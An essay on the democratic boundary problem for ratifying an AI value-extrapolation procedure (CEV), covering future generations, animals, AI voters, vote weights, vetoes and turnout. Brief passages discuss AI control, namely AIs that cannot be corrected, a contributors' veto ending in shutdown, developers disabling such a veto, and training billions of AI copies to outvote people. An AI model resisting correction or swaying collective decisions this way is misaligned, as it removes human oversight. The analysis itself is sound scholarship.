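The reply about common interests is more persuasive when applied to coercion. Whoever is alive in 2200 will live under the values the voters chose. If the AI fences the coast and keeps Maria out, it coerces her, even though she would not exist without the AI. Similarly, a child whose parents met because a slaveholder bought them both owes her existence to slavery, but she is still subject to her master's will. The all-subjected principle can therefore give future people a claim even if Tännsjö is right that the vote doesn't affect their interests.

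The AI will also keep making decisions after Maria is born. When she is thirty, it can leave the fence up or take it down, and she will exist either way, so this decision can make her better or worse off. Tännsjö could answer that the later decision affects her, not the original vote. That is a good answer for ordinary laws, which a later parliament can repeal. But if the voters launch an AI that nobody can correct, they have in effect made the later decisions too.

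Tännsjö concludes that when a decision concerns the distant future, voters should ask which option is morally right rather than try to add up people's interests. He relies on Condorcet's theorem that a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter if each voter is right more than half the time. If each is right 60% of the time and they judge independently, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Nobody knows whether voters would do better than chance in choosing between A and B, and people who disagree about values may not agree that there is a right answer.

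He also warns that when some of the people affected can't take part, including only the rest may bias the decision in favour of those included, and that it might be better to include none of them. This warning becomes important if his main argument fails and a ratification vote does affect people in 2200. An electorate of living people then has this bias, and the organisers need some way to correct it.

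### One vote for every future person

The simplest correction would be for proxies to cast one vote for each person not yet born. Roughly 130 million babies are born each year, which adds up to 13 billion over a century, compared with 8.3 billion people alive now. Even if births fell by a third, the total would be about 8.7 billion. The table assumes that births stay constant and that all 5.9 billion living adults vote.

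| How far ahead the proxies look | Votes they cast | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.3 billion | 18% |
| 50 years | 6.5 billion | 52% |
| 100 years | 13 billion | 69% |
| 1,000 years | 130 billion | 96% |

If proxies for future generations look more than about 45 years ahead, they can outvote all living adults combined. If they look a century ahead and split 60 to 40 in favour of procedure B, procedure A needs 72% of the living voters to win. Whoever sets the number of years and appoints the proxies therefore largely decides which procedure wins.

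The number of future people may also depend on which procedure is chosen. Tännsjö imagines a choice between a future with ten billion very happy people and one with eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If every possible person has a proxy with one vote, the second future wins by eleven billion votes to ten billion, which he thinks is the wrong answer.

Arrhenius examines a more careful version in a chapter of *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, edited by Bowman (2022). He gives each future person a "guardian angel", an ideal proxy who always votes for what is best for that person. Each vote is weighted by the person's stake, which is the difference between her welfare in the two outcomes. If she exists in only one of them, her stake is her welfare there. The winning margin then equals the difference in total welfare between the outcomes,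 so the outcome with the larger total always wins, as total utilitarianism recommends.

Suppose that in Tännsjö's example each very happy life has a welfare of 80 and each barely worthwhile life a welfare of 1. The happy future now wins by 800 billion to 11 billion. But if the other future contained more than 800 billion people, their guardian angels would win, even though each has a very small vote. Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the view that such a future is better, and Tännsjö accepts that view. Arrhenius points out that one could treat the result as a new argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, or as proof that this voting scheme is a bad way to represent the future.

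All this assumes that existing can be better for someone than never existing. If it can, the proxies will favour whichever procedure leads the AI to create the greatest total welfare, perhaps by creating an enormous number of people. If it can't, people who would exist in only one of the two futures have nothing at stake, and their proxies have no reason to vote for either. The decision is then left to people already alive and the few who will be born whichever option wins. The organisers of a ratification would therefore have to take a position on this disputed philosophical question before they could count the proxies' votes.

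### Experiments on speaking for the future

Future generations might need only a small say in a decision if someone speaking for them could persuade the living. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 180 students at a Japanese university, in twelve chains of five three-person groups. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money to share. The first group in a chain could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If a group took the larger sum, both sums fell by 900 yen for the next group; otherwise they stayed the same. In seven of the chains, the experimenters told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the later groups, although that member's own pay still came from whatever the group took.

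Groups without a representative of the future took the smaller sum 7 times out of 25 (28%), while groups with one took it 21 times out of 35 (60%). The representatives seem to have changed other members' minds. By the end of the discussion, 54% of those members favoured the smaller sum, compared with 28% of students in groups without a representative.

The difference was greatest in groups with at least one member who scored as less generous on a questionnaire. Of these groups, 13 of the 21 with a representative took the smaller sum, and none of the nine without one did. When all three members scored as generous, the representative made little difference (8 of 14 groups took the smaller sum with one, compared with 7 of 16 without). But the students filled in the questionnaire after making their decision, which may have influenced their answers.

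The evidence is weaker than 60 groups suggests, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Among the first groups, which had nothing to copy, five of the seven with a representative took the smaller sum, as did one of the five without. Among the last groups the pattern reversed, with two of the seven with a representative and three of the five without taking the smaller sum, though these numbers are too small to mean much. Kamijo and colleagues also worry that the students may have wanted to please the professors who instructed them, and that one representative among three people is a large share. A few representatives among billions of voters might have far less influence.

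Voters may also protect later people when nobody represents them. Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), gave groups of five people a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. When people decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of ten, but the pool refilled after the first group in only 4 of the 18 games that continued to a second. When people voted by each proposing an amount, and everyone had to take the median, all 20 pools lasted to the end of the game.

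Voting worked mainly because it stopped a greedy minority from ruining the pool. If 68% of people are moderate, a random group of five will be all moderate only about 15% of the time, but it will have a moderate majority about 81% of the time. People also became more moderate when they voted, perhaps because they no longer feared that others would take advantage of them.

But the vote had to bind everyone. In another version, three of the five people voted while the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' choices to simulate 15 generations, and 1.5% of the pools survived, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five. A ratification vote that binds one AI developer but not its rival could fail in the same way.

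A decision that binds everyone does not protect future generations if most people prefer to take more. In the Japanese experiment the group's choice bound all three members, but most groups without a representative still chose the larger sum, possibly because this only made the next group somewhat poorer, whereas a greedy group in the other game left its successors with nothing. People are also less willing to protect the future when they have to give up more to do it. When Hauser and colleagues lowered the amount a group could safely take, each reduction of ten units made a pool about 15 percentage points less likely to survive.

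In both games, everybody knew that later players wanted more money. A representative of the future in a ratification vote would have to guess whether people in 2200 would rather have their values idealized individually or as members of communities. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* explains the role as a way to help living people feel good about decisions that put later generations first. That might make voters more generous, but they still wouldn't know which procedure would be better for later generations.

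### Giving the future a smaller say

The organisers could give future generations a fixed block of votes, so that the result would no longer depend on how many years ahead the proxies look. If the block is 10% of all votes and the proxies all choose B, A needs about 56% of the living voters to win. With a block of 20% it needs 62.5%, and with a third it needs 75%. The living would still decide when they largely agreed, and the proxies would decide close votes. But the all-affected principle gives no basis for choosing a block of 10% rather than 30%.

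Several philosophers, beginning with Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, have similarly proposed reserving seats in parliaments for representatives of future generations. Tännsjö objects that future people could never hold these representatives to account. Kavka and Warren compare the representatives to trustees who look after an estate for heirs not yet born. But a trustee usually has a will to follow, while a proxy for the people of 2200 has no instructions about A and B. If the organisers appoint proxies who already favour B, they give B extra votes. They could avoid this by drawing the proxies at random from living adults and asking them to argue for later generations, as the Japanese students did.

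A veto requires less guesswork about what future people will value. Whatever else people in 2200 want, they will probably want to be able to change the arrangements they inherit. A commissioner for future generations could therefore have the power to block any procedure that nobody could later revise, but not to choose among the others.

Delaying the vote would help living children but could never produce a complete electorate. If the organisers waited 18 years, every child now alive would be an adult, but about 2.3 billion more children would have been born. Ratifying a procedure for perhaps 20 years and then voting again would be better, because each generation would get a turn. This would work only if the AI accepted correction. Later voters would also have grown up under the first procedure, which might have shaped what they want.

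Giving parents an extra vote for each child would add 2.4 billion votes, or 29% of the total, but would do nothing directly for people born later. A fisher might also use her daughter's vote to support B, although the daughter will want to leave the town. Experiments in Japan give another reason for caution. In an online test with 2,000 parents, those with small children were generous to future generations when they voted in the ordinary way, but less so when they voted as proxies. In a laboratory test, some people who had voted to share money equally with a voteless future player stopped doing so once somebody else held an extra vote for that player. They may have felt that the future was now someone else's responsibility.

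Yudkowsky's approach would let the idealized wishes of the living determine how much the future matters, so it needs no proxies. Baum thinks this is risky because people tend to value the present more than the future, so later generations may get little consideration unless the designers include them from the start. He cites a review of 41 studies in which the rate at which people discounted the future ranged from minus 6% a year to infinity. At 3% a year, a harm a century from now counts for about 5% as much as the same harm today. At minus 6%, it counts for nearly 490 times as much as the same harm today, and at an infinite rate it doesn't count at all.

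A defender could reply that idealization is supposed to improve on people as these studies measured them. But A and B might improve people in different directions. Someone reflecting alone might think mostly about her own lifetime, while townspeople reflecting together might think about their town's next three centuries. If the future were left to the idealized wishes of the living, it would then depend on which procedure won the vote.

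If the AI can be corrected, a limited term followed by another vote seems the best of these remedies, because it lets future people cast their own votes. If the AI can't be corrected, the case for a veto is strong, because the living would otherwise be making a decision that nobody after them could change.

### The dead, animals and AI systems

For each of the dead, animals and AI systems, separate arguments are needed for a vote, a place in the extrapolation base and protection of welfare. The dead can't vote, and a proxy would have to guess their views on procedures that few of them had heard of. More than 100 billion people have died, so equal proxy votes for them would far outnumber the votes of the living. On most views their welfare no longer needs protecting, which leaves the question of whether their values belong in the base.

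Arbital leaves out people who have already died to keep the boundary simple, although it concedes that their idealized wishes would probably be less alien than those of any other group it excludes. One weakness of this boundary is that it depends on when the AI starts. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would remove that many from the group whose values the AI idealizes. The organisers could prevent this by including everyone who was alive on the day of the vote.

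Animals' welfare can clearly need protecting, and Arbital's reasons for leaving mammals out of the base are more open to dispute. One reason is that including them might be a mistake, while idealized humans could always admit them later. But excluding them may also be a mistake, and the people who would have to correct it benefit from it, as men did when only they could vote.

The minority whom Arbital expects to protect animals would have to use up some of its influence over the AI to do so. Arbital considers this fair, because the programmers have no special reason to favour one group's concerns over another's. But under this argument, the suffering of animals counts as one more thing that some people happen to care about. Baum argues more directly for the animals, warning that robots on factory farms could continue the present abuse, or make it worse, if they learned their values only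 from humans. If they learned from the livestock as well, they might treat the animals better, though this might reduce the supply of meat.

Arbital's remaining reason is that idealized animals might want very strange things, such as to rule over other animals that suffer. Baum raises the related difficulty that nobody knows what it is like to be a cow or a frog, so a designer would have to make sweeping assumptions to read a cow's values from her brain or behaviour. This is a good reason to keep animals out of the base and not to give them proxy votes, but not to leave them unprotected, because we know much more about what hurts a cow than about what she would want after reflection. The organisers could require every procedure on the ballot to rule out severe cruelty to animals, whatever idealized humans turned out to want. Some voters would object that the organisers were imposing their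 own values, but any decision about whose wishes count also imposes values.

Unlike the dead and animals, some AI systems could fill in a ballot paper. According to a chapter by Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg in Bowman's collection, neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle excludes AI systems simply for being AI. To qualify, an AI would have to be capable of acting as an agent and have interests that matter morally for its own sake, and they are not sure that any AI ever will. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Baum cites, would avoid the problem by never building machines that deserve such standing.

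If an AI did qualify, equal votes would create a serious problem because people can copy it. Baum notes that AIs could easily outnumber humans, but he thinks excluding them for that reason would arguably be unjust, and compares this with South Africa's white minority denying the vote to the black majority. The comparison is weaker if someone makes the copies in order to win. A developer that wanted procedure A could train a system to prefer A and then run six billion copies, enough to outvote every living adult. Counting all the copies as one voter would prevent this, but the developer would still have shaped that voter's opinion.

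Arbital leaves minds elsewhere in the universe out of the base partly because they are not here to protest. That reason would not apply to an AI system that could refuse to cooperate, so Arbital's argument might support including such a system.

The entry considers the danger to artificial minds that have no say. In its example, 90% of people, even after idealization, would happily let themselves own artificial people as slaves. The contributors' veto is meant to guard against this. The AI would first work out what everyone would want and then check whether the contributors, once idealized, could accept the result. If they could not, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if they had the power. If the contributors rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down. This would protect artificial people only if the contributors cared about them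 more than everyone else did, and the contributors might be the people with the most to gain from owning them.

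## Equal votes, weighted votes and vetoes

Once the organisers know who may vote, they have to decide how much each vote counts. The all-affected principle makes equal votes harder to defend. If someone gets a vote because a decision affects her, a person it affects ten times as much seems to deserve a vote that counts for more.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) accepts this conclusion and argues that power "should be proportional to individual stakes". A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects her interests, which may not match how strongly she feels about it. Equal votes are then right only when stakes are roughly equal, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they are in most national elections. Someone with no stake gets no vote, so the same rule decides who votes and how much each vote counts. The paper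 adds that every election so far has used unequal weights, since outsiders' votes count for zero.

Suppose the sixty people who live away from the coast vote for procedure A, and the forty fishers vote for procedure B. With equal votes, A wins by 60 to 40. If the choice matters three times as much to each fisher, and her vote counts for three, B wins by 120 to 60. B is also better for the hundred people overall, because the fishers gain 120 units of welfare from it and the others lose 60. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that, in general, the option with the higher total welfare wins if everyone votes according to her interests and her vote is weighted by the size of her gain or loss.

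The total can also favour people who are badly off. On a square-root scale, for example, a rise in welfare from 1 to 4 counts as 1, while a rise from 16 to 19 counts as about 0.36. The worse-off person's vote would then weigh nearly three times as much for the same gain.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people still need to vote even if the organisers already know the stakes, because knowing how much a choice matters to someone is not enough to tell which option they prefer. For example, the organisers may know that the choice of procedure matters more to fishers without knowing which procedure the fishers prefer.

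*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) defends proportional votes because they give people more control over their own lives. In its example, three people vote on three proposals, and each has a large stake in passing a different one and a small stake in defeating the other two. If votes are equal, all three proposals fail by two to one and everyone loses the one they care about most, but if votes are proportional to stakes, all three pass. This argument is less persuasive for a ratification, which is a single decision, because the sixty people whom the weights defeat would not get their way on something else in return.

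Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose instead that everyone get the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. If the ratification were the only ballot in the scheme, everyone would use all their voting power on it, and votes would be equal again.

### Political equality and the measurement of stakes

Unequal votes have a bad history. Lagerspetz describes Swedish and Finnish local elections that gave a voter between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax he paid. In Prussia, the richest 13 to 20% of men chose two thirds of the electors. Defenders of these systems argued partly that people with more property had more at stake. Lagerspetz finds this argument consistent with the all-affected principle but plainly incompatible with democracy.

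Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money is not necessarily a large interest. A billionaire may hardly notice losing millions on an investment, while a few poor people may lose a place their way of life depends on. That is a fair answer about which weights would be right, but somebody still has to set them. Lagerspetz objects that proportional voting assumes agreement about what the issues are, whose interests they affect and how much, and how to balance those interests fairly, though political disputes are largely about these questions.

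The problem is worse when the vote is on how to find out what people's interests are. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes by a theory of justice, and Angell and Huseby object that the voters never chose that theory. But Angell and Huseby's own measure, the effect on a person's autonomy, also depends on a view of what she would want for herself, and procedures A and B give different answers to that. An organiser who calculates the fishers' stakes therefore has to side with one procedure before the vote, as with their compensation.

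Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny argue that unequal votes, even if based on accurate measurements, would make people's relations unequal. Bengtson (2020) replies in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* that people can still relate as moral and social equals when their votes differ, and that unequal votes are sometimes more just. A fisher with three votes on fishing need not look down on anyone. It seems harder to say the same of a permanent ranking of whose views about human values matter more. Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, contrast an equal say with enough of a say. The second standard would let weights vary above some minimum, but one person among 5.9 billion adults has so small a say that it is hard to tell what "enough" would mean.

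### Votes by years left to live

Expected years of life look easier to measure than a person's stake in their values. If the AI will act for as long as anyone now living is alive, a 25-year-old with 60 years left will live under the result four times as long as a 70-year-old with 15, so weighting by years would give her four times the vote. In a town of 30 such 25-year-olds and 70 such 70-year-olds, with one vote per remaining year, the young would have 1,800 votes and the old 1,050, so 30% of the town could overrule the other 70%.

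Giving younger people a larger vote would be less unfair than it looks in elections that recur throughout people's lives, because nearly everyone would have the larger vote when young and the smaller one when old. But a ratification might happen only once, and people who were already old then would never have had the larger vote.

The weights would also penalise people who are likely to die early. A 30-year-old who can expect to reach 60 would get 30 votes, while one who can expect to reach 85 would get 55. Poverty often explains much of that difference in life expectancy.

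Remaining years are also not a good measure of a person's stake. The AI might cure a woman with a year to live if it pursued medical research quickly enough. If only one of the two procedures would lead to that research, she has more at stake than almost anybody, yet she gets one sixtieth of the 25-year-old's vote. The AI might also change how long people live. If it added 500 years to everyone's life, the 25-year-old would have 560 years left and the 70-year-old 515, and the ratio of their votes would shrink from four to one to about 1.09 to one.

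An AI acting for everyone could raise the stakes for all people without making them equal, so high stakes alone do not justify equal votes. The relevant stake is how much the choice between A and B matters to a person, rather than how much having the AI matters. If both procedures would lead the AI to cure diseases and prevent wars, the choice between them might matter little to an inland bank clerk and a great deal to a fisher.

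A better reason for equal votes is that nobody can say with much confidence, before the AI has run either procedure, who would gain from which. A fisher who expects B to protect her town may be wrong. Unequal weights would mostly reflect the organisers' guesses. Where a group's special stake is already obvious, the organisers could protect it directly, for instance by leaving decisions about the fishing grounds to local people, without giving the group's members extra votes on everything else.

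### People, states, or both

The organisers could also give weight to states. Baum notes that grouping voters can change the winner, as it did in the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2016, when the candidate with more votes lost. A double majority counts both voters and states. Switzerland requires one for changes to its constitution, which pass only if most voters and most cantons support them.

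In the table, a world of 1,000 people has one state of 600 and four of 100 each. Procedure C is a compromise that idealizes people both individually and in their communities and acts only where the two results agree. Each voter may approve as many procedures as she likes.

| Procedure | Approvals in the large state | Approvals in each small state | People in favour | States with a majority in favour |
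|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 540 | 20 | 620 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 420 | 4 |
| C | 280 | 60 | 520 | 4 |

If the organisers count people, A wins with 620 approvals. If each state casts one vote for its favourite, B wins by four to one. Only C has a majority of both people and states, although it is nobody's favourite in any state.

Neither procedure would pass if C were not on the ballot. A double majority therefore gives each of the two groups a veto, and its effect depends on what happens when they disagree. If the developer may choose when they disagree, a developer that prefers A has a reason to encourage deadlock.

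The 97 smallest members of the United Nations are a majority of its 193 states but contain less than 5% of the world's population. Bare majorities in those countries, less than 2.5% of all people, could use the second veto to block a procedure that everyone else wanted.

Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that such rules need not depart from political equality. Equal votes don't make a minority that loses every vote equal to the majority, which also has the power of numbers. This is a good reason to protect lasting minorities, but protecting them through states is imprecise. Iceland would gain a great deal of influence, while a minority spread across several large countries would gain none.

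States' votes could instead rise with population, but less than proportionally. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) find in *On the democratic weights of nations* that delegates' votes should be proportional to the square root of population if people's preferences are independent of each other. India has about 3,700 times as many people as Iceland, so it would have about 61 times as many votes. If opinion divides along national lines, the weights should be much closer to proportional to population. The right weights for a ratification therefore depend on whether people's views of A and B divide by nationality, which nobody has measured.

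### The contributors' check

Arbital adds a contributors' veto to CEV in case most people want something terrible even after idealization. The veto would operate within one of the procedures that might be on the ballot.

1. The AI works out what everyone alive would want, as though nobody were going to check. If an idealized person would worry about the check, the AI removes that worry, so that it cannot influence the result.
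2. The AI works out what the contributors alone would want, giving more weight to those who contributed more. It uses their idealized wishes only to accept or reject the first result, not to amend it.
3. If they accept, the AI acts on what everyone would want.
4. If they reject it, the AI starts again with everyone, but leaves out any part of a person's idealized thinking that, given unchecked power, would disregard what other people wanted and how they fared.
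5. The contributors' idealized wishes then accept or reject this fallback version. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and people reconsider what to do.

The AI also removes any thought that a rejection might get the contributors something they would like better, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

This veto, held by a second electorate, is fairly restrained because the contributors cannot choose the future they would most enjoy. Idealizing them also deals with a problem that Arbital illustrates with the ancient Greeks, who might have rejected in horror a future without glorious deaths in battle, whereas idealized Greeks might have got over their horror.

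The choice of electorate is harder to defend, because people get votes for contributing money or work, not for having a stake in the outcome. Arbital suggests several ways to measure a contribution, including how much people did and what share that was of what they could have done. These two measures can rank people in opposite orders. A billionaire who gives $1 billion out of $100 billion contributes far more than a teacher who gives $100 out of the $200 she can spare, but the teacher gives half of what she could and the billionaire gives 1%.

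The boundary problem also returns, because someone has to decide who contributed. Engineers and investors obviously did. The taxpayers who funded the engineers' universities also contributed in some sense, as did the people whose writing the developers used to train the AI. If all of them count, the second electorate starts to resemble the first.

Arbital's defence is that the contributors' own power "may not be used against us". If they would regret having built the AI, fairness does not oblige them to run it. This seems right, since an engineer may refuse to build something she thinks is monstrous. But it only justifies stopping, which the contributors could do anyway before they started the AI. It does not explain why only they should have a veto. A fisher might regret the AI just as much. If it shut down, she would have no machine to fall back on, whereas the contributors would still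 have their equipment and expertise and would probably lead the reconsideration. A random sample of the world's adults, idealized in the same way, could perform the same check without giving the contributors that advantage.

### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, objects that a small group could get its way because of the harm it wants to do, if idealized people bargain as though a randomly chosen person might get everything. Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that heretics deserve the worst possible punishment. Because they aren't bluffing, others can stop them voting for that punishment only by offering them something else they want. That could be a lesser but still horrific punishment, which most heretics would accept to avoid a small chance of the worst one.

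*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, his 2025 follow-up, sets out the general rule that people get more bargaining power the more harm they want to do. Suppose the fanatics are 1% of the population, and everyone else values the best future at 1 and the fanatics' preferred future at −10. Failing to agree is then worth 0.99 − 0.10, or 0.89, to the others, so they would give up about a tenth of the best future's value to reach an agreement. If they valued the fanatics' future at −50, they would give up about half, and at −100, as in the earlier example, they would give up all of it.

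A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* objected that this works only if harm can get worse without limit. If harm has a limit, a severe punishment and the worst possible one may be almost equally bad, so heretics would have no reason to accept the first to avoid the second. Cederborg replied with a case that needs no such extremes, in which the fanatics offer to spare heretics willing to convert. A limit does help against very small groups. If no future could be more than 1,000 times as bad as the best one is good, fanatics would need to be about 0.1% of humankind, or 8.3 million people, to extract everything.

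Removing the random choice brings back the older problem of a majority harming a minority. Cederborg imagines a united 51% who think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49%. In ordinary politics they would probably not bother, because persecution risks civil war. But if an AI follows the majority and can hurt the minority safely, even a mild preference is enough. He also considers allowing only actions that leave nobody worse off, but among billions of people every possible action, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off.

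Giving more weight to stronger wishes can fail too. One method rescales everyone's preferences so that they vary equally across the possible futures, then adds them up. Suppose there are a million futures, and an ordinary person finds half of them good and half bad. Bob wants only one and considers the rest equally worthless. After rescaling, the gap between the best and worst futures is 2 for the ordinary person and about 1,000 for Bob, so he can outvote nearly 500 people who want the opposite. With 3 × 10²⁰ futures, he could outvote everyone alive.

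In the ratification vote, fanatics who make up 1% of voters have 1% of the votes and can extract very little. They become dangerous if voters ratify a procedure that lets them bargain in this way.

The contributors' check might catch the mistake, since most contributors would presumably reject a future run by fanatics. But the check could also fail if the AI combines the contributors' wishes by the same faulty method. Among 200 contributors with equal weight, a single fanatic could extract everything once the harm he wanted was about 200 times as bad as the best future was good, whereas among all humankind he would have to want harm billions of times as bad.

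*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, which Cederborg also wrote in 2023, makes a broader version of this point about a veto held by one idealized person. The same mistaken assumption about human minds may distort both the AI's goal and the idealized person who is supposed to reject that goal. Even a veto that works as designed might not protect anyone, and the AI could still hurt the person whose idealized self approved it. If the veto kept blocking the AI while a rival was close to launching a worse one, the developers might decide that the veto was broken and disable it.

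### Excluding people or some of their wishes

The simplest defence against fanatics would be to deny them a vote. Baum asks whether serial killers and would-be dictators should have standing, and notes that some democracies bar convicted felons from voting. But somebody would have to decide who counts as antisocial, and ideas about madness and deviance have changed greatly over the centuries. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think taking the vote from criminals is usually unjustified, because people in prison still have a stake in political decisions, especially those that will affect them after their release. A murderer will live under the AI's values like everyone else, and one vote in 5.9 billion gives him little chance to do harm.

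It seems better to exclude some wishes than to exclude people. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable all-affected principle would exclude an interest in harming others. Under Cederborg's more precise proposal, the AI would ignore a wish about a person unless it expressed concern for that person's well-being or that person approved of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics could then no longer threaten anyone, but would keep their say over their own lives.

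Arbital's fallback version removes much more. If 90% of people would happily own artificial people as slaves, and the AI left out every part of their thinking that disregarded others, the remaining 10%, about 830 million people, might decide most of what happened. Arbital calls this poetic justice, because people who think it acceptable to disregard others can hardly complain when others disregard them. But that argument applies only to people whom the AI has classified correctly.

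Both filters need a definition of concern for other people. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that torture will save a heretic's soul, and may say he cares about the heretic's well-being more than anyone else does. Most of us would want the AI to ignore him, but to do that it must already have a view of well-being that doesn't come from him. The heretic's refusal is a more reliable guide than the inquisitor's motives. Cederborg's rule would work better here if it required Steve's approval in every case. But the AI would then also have to ignore a mother's wish that her adult son stop drinking, unless he agreed.

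## People who are entitled to vote and do not

Even if a ratification vote is open to every adult and counts all votes equally, the winning side might be a small share of humankind. If half of the world's 5.9 billion adults vote and 55% of those voters choose procedure A, A wins with about 1.6 billion votes, or 19.5% of living people. Another 16% vote for procedure B, and 35.5% are adults who do not vote. The remaining 29% are under 18, according to Global Issues' *Changing Age Distributions of Populations* (2026).

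Governments often win national elections on similar shares, and few people consider the results invalid. But someone who skips a national election can vote again in a few years, while a ratification might happen only once. The reasons nearly 3 billion adults did not vote therefore matter more than usual. Some will have chosen not to. Others will have been stopped by a government, lacked an identity document, or never heard of the ballot.

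### What staying home can mean

A person who decides not to vote may be happy with either procedure or dislike both. She may expect her side to win without her, think one vote among billions is pointless, or object to the whole project and not want to support it by voting. Turnout figures don't show which of these reasons people had.

Italy held a referendum in June 2025 on cutting the time a foreigner must wait for citizenship from ten years to five. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Low turnout scuttles Italy referendum on citizenship* (2025), the governing right-wing parties urged supporters to stay home instead of voting no, and the prime minister visited a polling station without casting a vote. Turnout was about 30%, below the required 50%, so the result was void. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the abrogative referendum on labor and citizenship*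 attributes the low turnout to a lack of interest in the questions and in referendums generally, which some politicians encouraged. Nobody knows how many of the 70% who did not vote opposed the change. The roughly 2.5 million foreigners who might have gained the right to apply could not vote.

Even people who go to the polls may skip a question about procedure. In Chile's October 2020 referendum, voters answered whether they wanted a new constitution and what kind of body should write it. On the first question, 0.5% of ballots were blank or invalid, compared with 5.4% on the second. Some voters may have found the second question dull or confusing. Others may have opposed a new constitution and seen no reason to choose who would write it. In a ratification vote, the only question would be about procedure.

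The organisers could learn more by adding choices to the ballot. In its guidelines on referendums, the Council of Europe recommends that voters be able to cast a blank vote, and that a ballot with several options include an option to keep things as they are. A ratification ballot could offer A, B, "neither" and "no preference". People who object to both procedures could then say so, although those who reject the vote itself would probably still stay away.

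Staying silent can amount to permission. One of Arbital's examples includes a woman who "has decided not to oppose" a project to build an AI based on CEV, and groups her with the project's funder and programmer. Her decision can count as permission because she knows about the project and could have opposed it. A person who has never heard of the ballot has made no such decision. She isn't indifferent either, since she might care a great deal once somebody explained what A and B would do to her town.

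### People kept from the polls

Organisers have to stop people voting twice, usually by asking for identification. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that more than 800 million people have no official proof of who they are. Over half of them are children, so perhaps 400 million are adults, about 7% of the world's adults. In sub-Saharan Africa only about 80% of adults have an ID. In nine countries fewer than 70% do, and in Niger the rate is as much as 20 percentage points higher for men than for women.

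Moving the vote online would exclude many more people. In 2024, 2.9 billion people had no digital ID they could use for online transactions. Voting by phone would not avoid the problem, because about 41% of adults without an ID say they cannot buy a SIM card.

These missing votes could decide a close result. If 2.95 billion people vote and A wins by 55% to 45%, its lead is about 295 million votes. If all 400 million adults without documents also voted, 87% of them would have to choose B to reverse the result. If A had won by 52% to 48%, only 65% would have to. Organisers could admit many of these people by letting neighbours vouch for their identity and marking each voter's finger with ink.

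*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists more deliberate ways of keeping eligible people from voting. White Americans, including members of the Ku Klux Klan, used violence against Black voters. Campaigners can tell their rivals' supporters the wrong election date, and employers can refuse to give staff time off to vote. Baum objects that nobody then measures these people's values, so those values can't affect the total.

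Whoever blocks a group from voting probably expects it to oppose the option they favour, so the missing votes are unlikely to divide as the others did. But if a government that favoured A blocked the group, that would not justify organisers in adding the missing votes to B's total. The government might have misjudged its people, or it might fear any free vote, whatever the question.

Suppose a government forbids the ballot in a country with 1.1 billion adults. If the organisers cancel the vote, they give that government a veto over everybody else. If they go ahead, those adults may have to live under a procedure they were never allowed to vote on. The organisers could keep the ballot open and the count sealed while they tried to reach them. They might have time, because Arbital recommends CEV only for a project's second AI, after a first one with a limited task has dealt with the immediate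 danger.

### How a quorum can make abstaining a winning tactic

Organisers who worry about low turnout can set a quorum, but the effect of not voting depends on the type of quorum. *What are the best quorum rules* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) compares three types. A turnout quorum requires a minimum share of the electorate, typically half, to vote. An approval quorum requires a minimum share, commonly 25% to 40%, to vote in favour. Under a rejection quorum, a proposal fails if a set share of the electorate votes against it, even if more people vote for it.

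The Council of Europe gives an example in which 48% of the electorate supports a proposal, 5% opposes it and 47% does not intend to vote. The table shows the result under each rule.

| Rule | If the 5% vote no | If the 5% stay home | What a non-vote does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Passes | Passes | Leaves the choice to those who vote |
| Turnout quorum of 50% | Passes, with 53% turnout | Fails, with 48% turnout | Can defeat the proposal |
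| Approval quorum of 40% | Passes | Passes | Adds nothing to the yes votes needed |
| Rejection quorum of 20% | Passes | Passes | Adds nothing to the no votes needed |

Suppose a referendum has a turnout quorum of 50%, and 48% of the electorate votes for the proposal. The 5% who oppose it can defeat it by not voting. The remaining 47% may have no view on the proposal, but their absence also helps to defeat it.

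Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues tested the rules on 216 students in Heidelberg, who voted in groups of nine for either change or the status quo. Voting cost the students a varying amount and earned them a small reward, which represented a sense of civic duty. The turnout quorum was four. Suppose one student has voted for the status quo and two for change. If a second supporter of the status quo votes, he meets the quorum and creates a tie, which gives change a 50% chance, whereas change is certain to fail if he abstains.

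The students responded to this incentive. When change was expected to have a narrow majority, supporters of the status quo voted about 46% of the time with no quorum, 25% with a turnout quorum, 43% with an approval quorum and 61% with a rejection quorum. The turnout quorum also made the less popular option more likely to win, whichever it was, but only by 4 to 11 percentage points. One vote matters far more among nine people than among billions, so these effects may not be the same size in a worldwide ballot.

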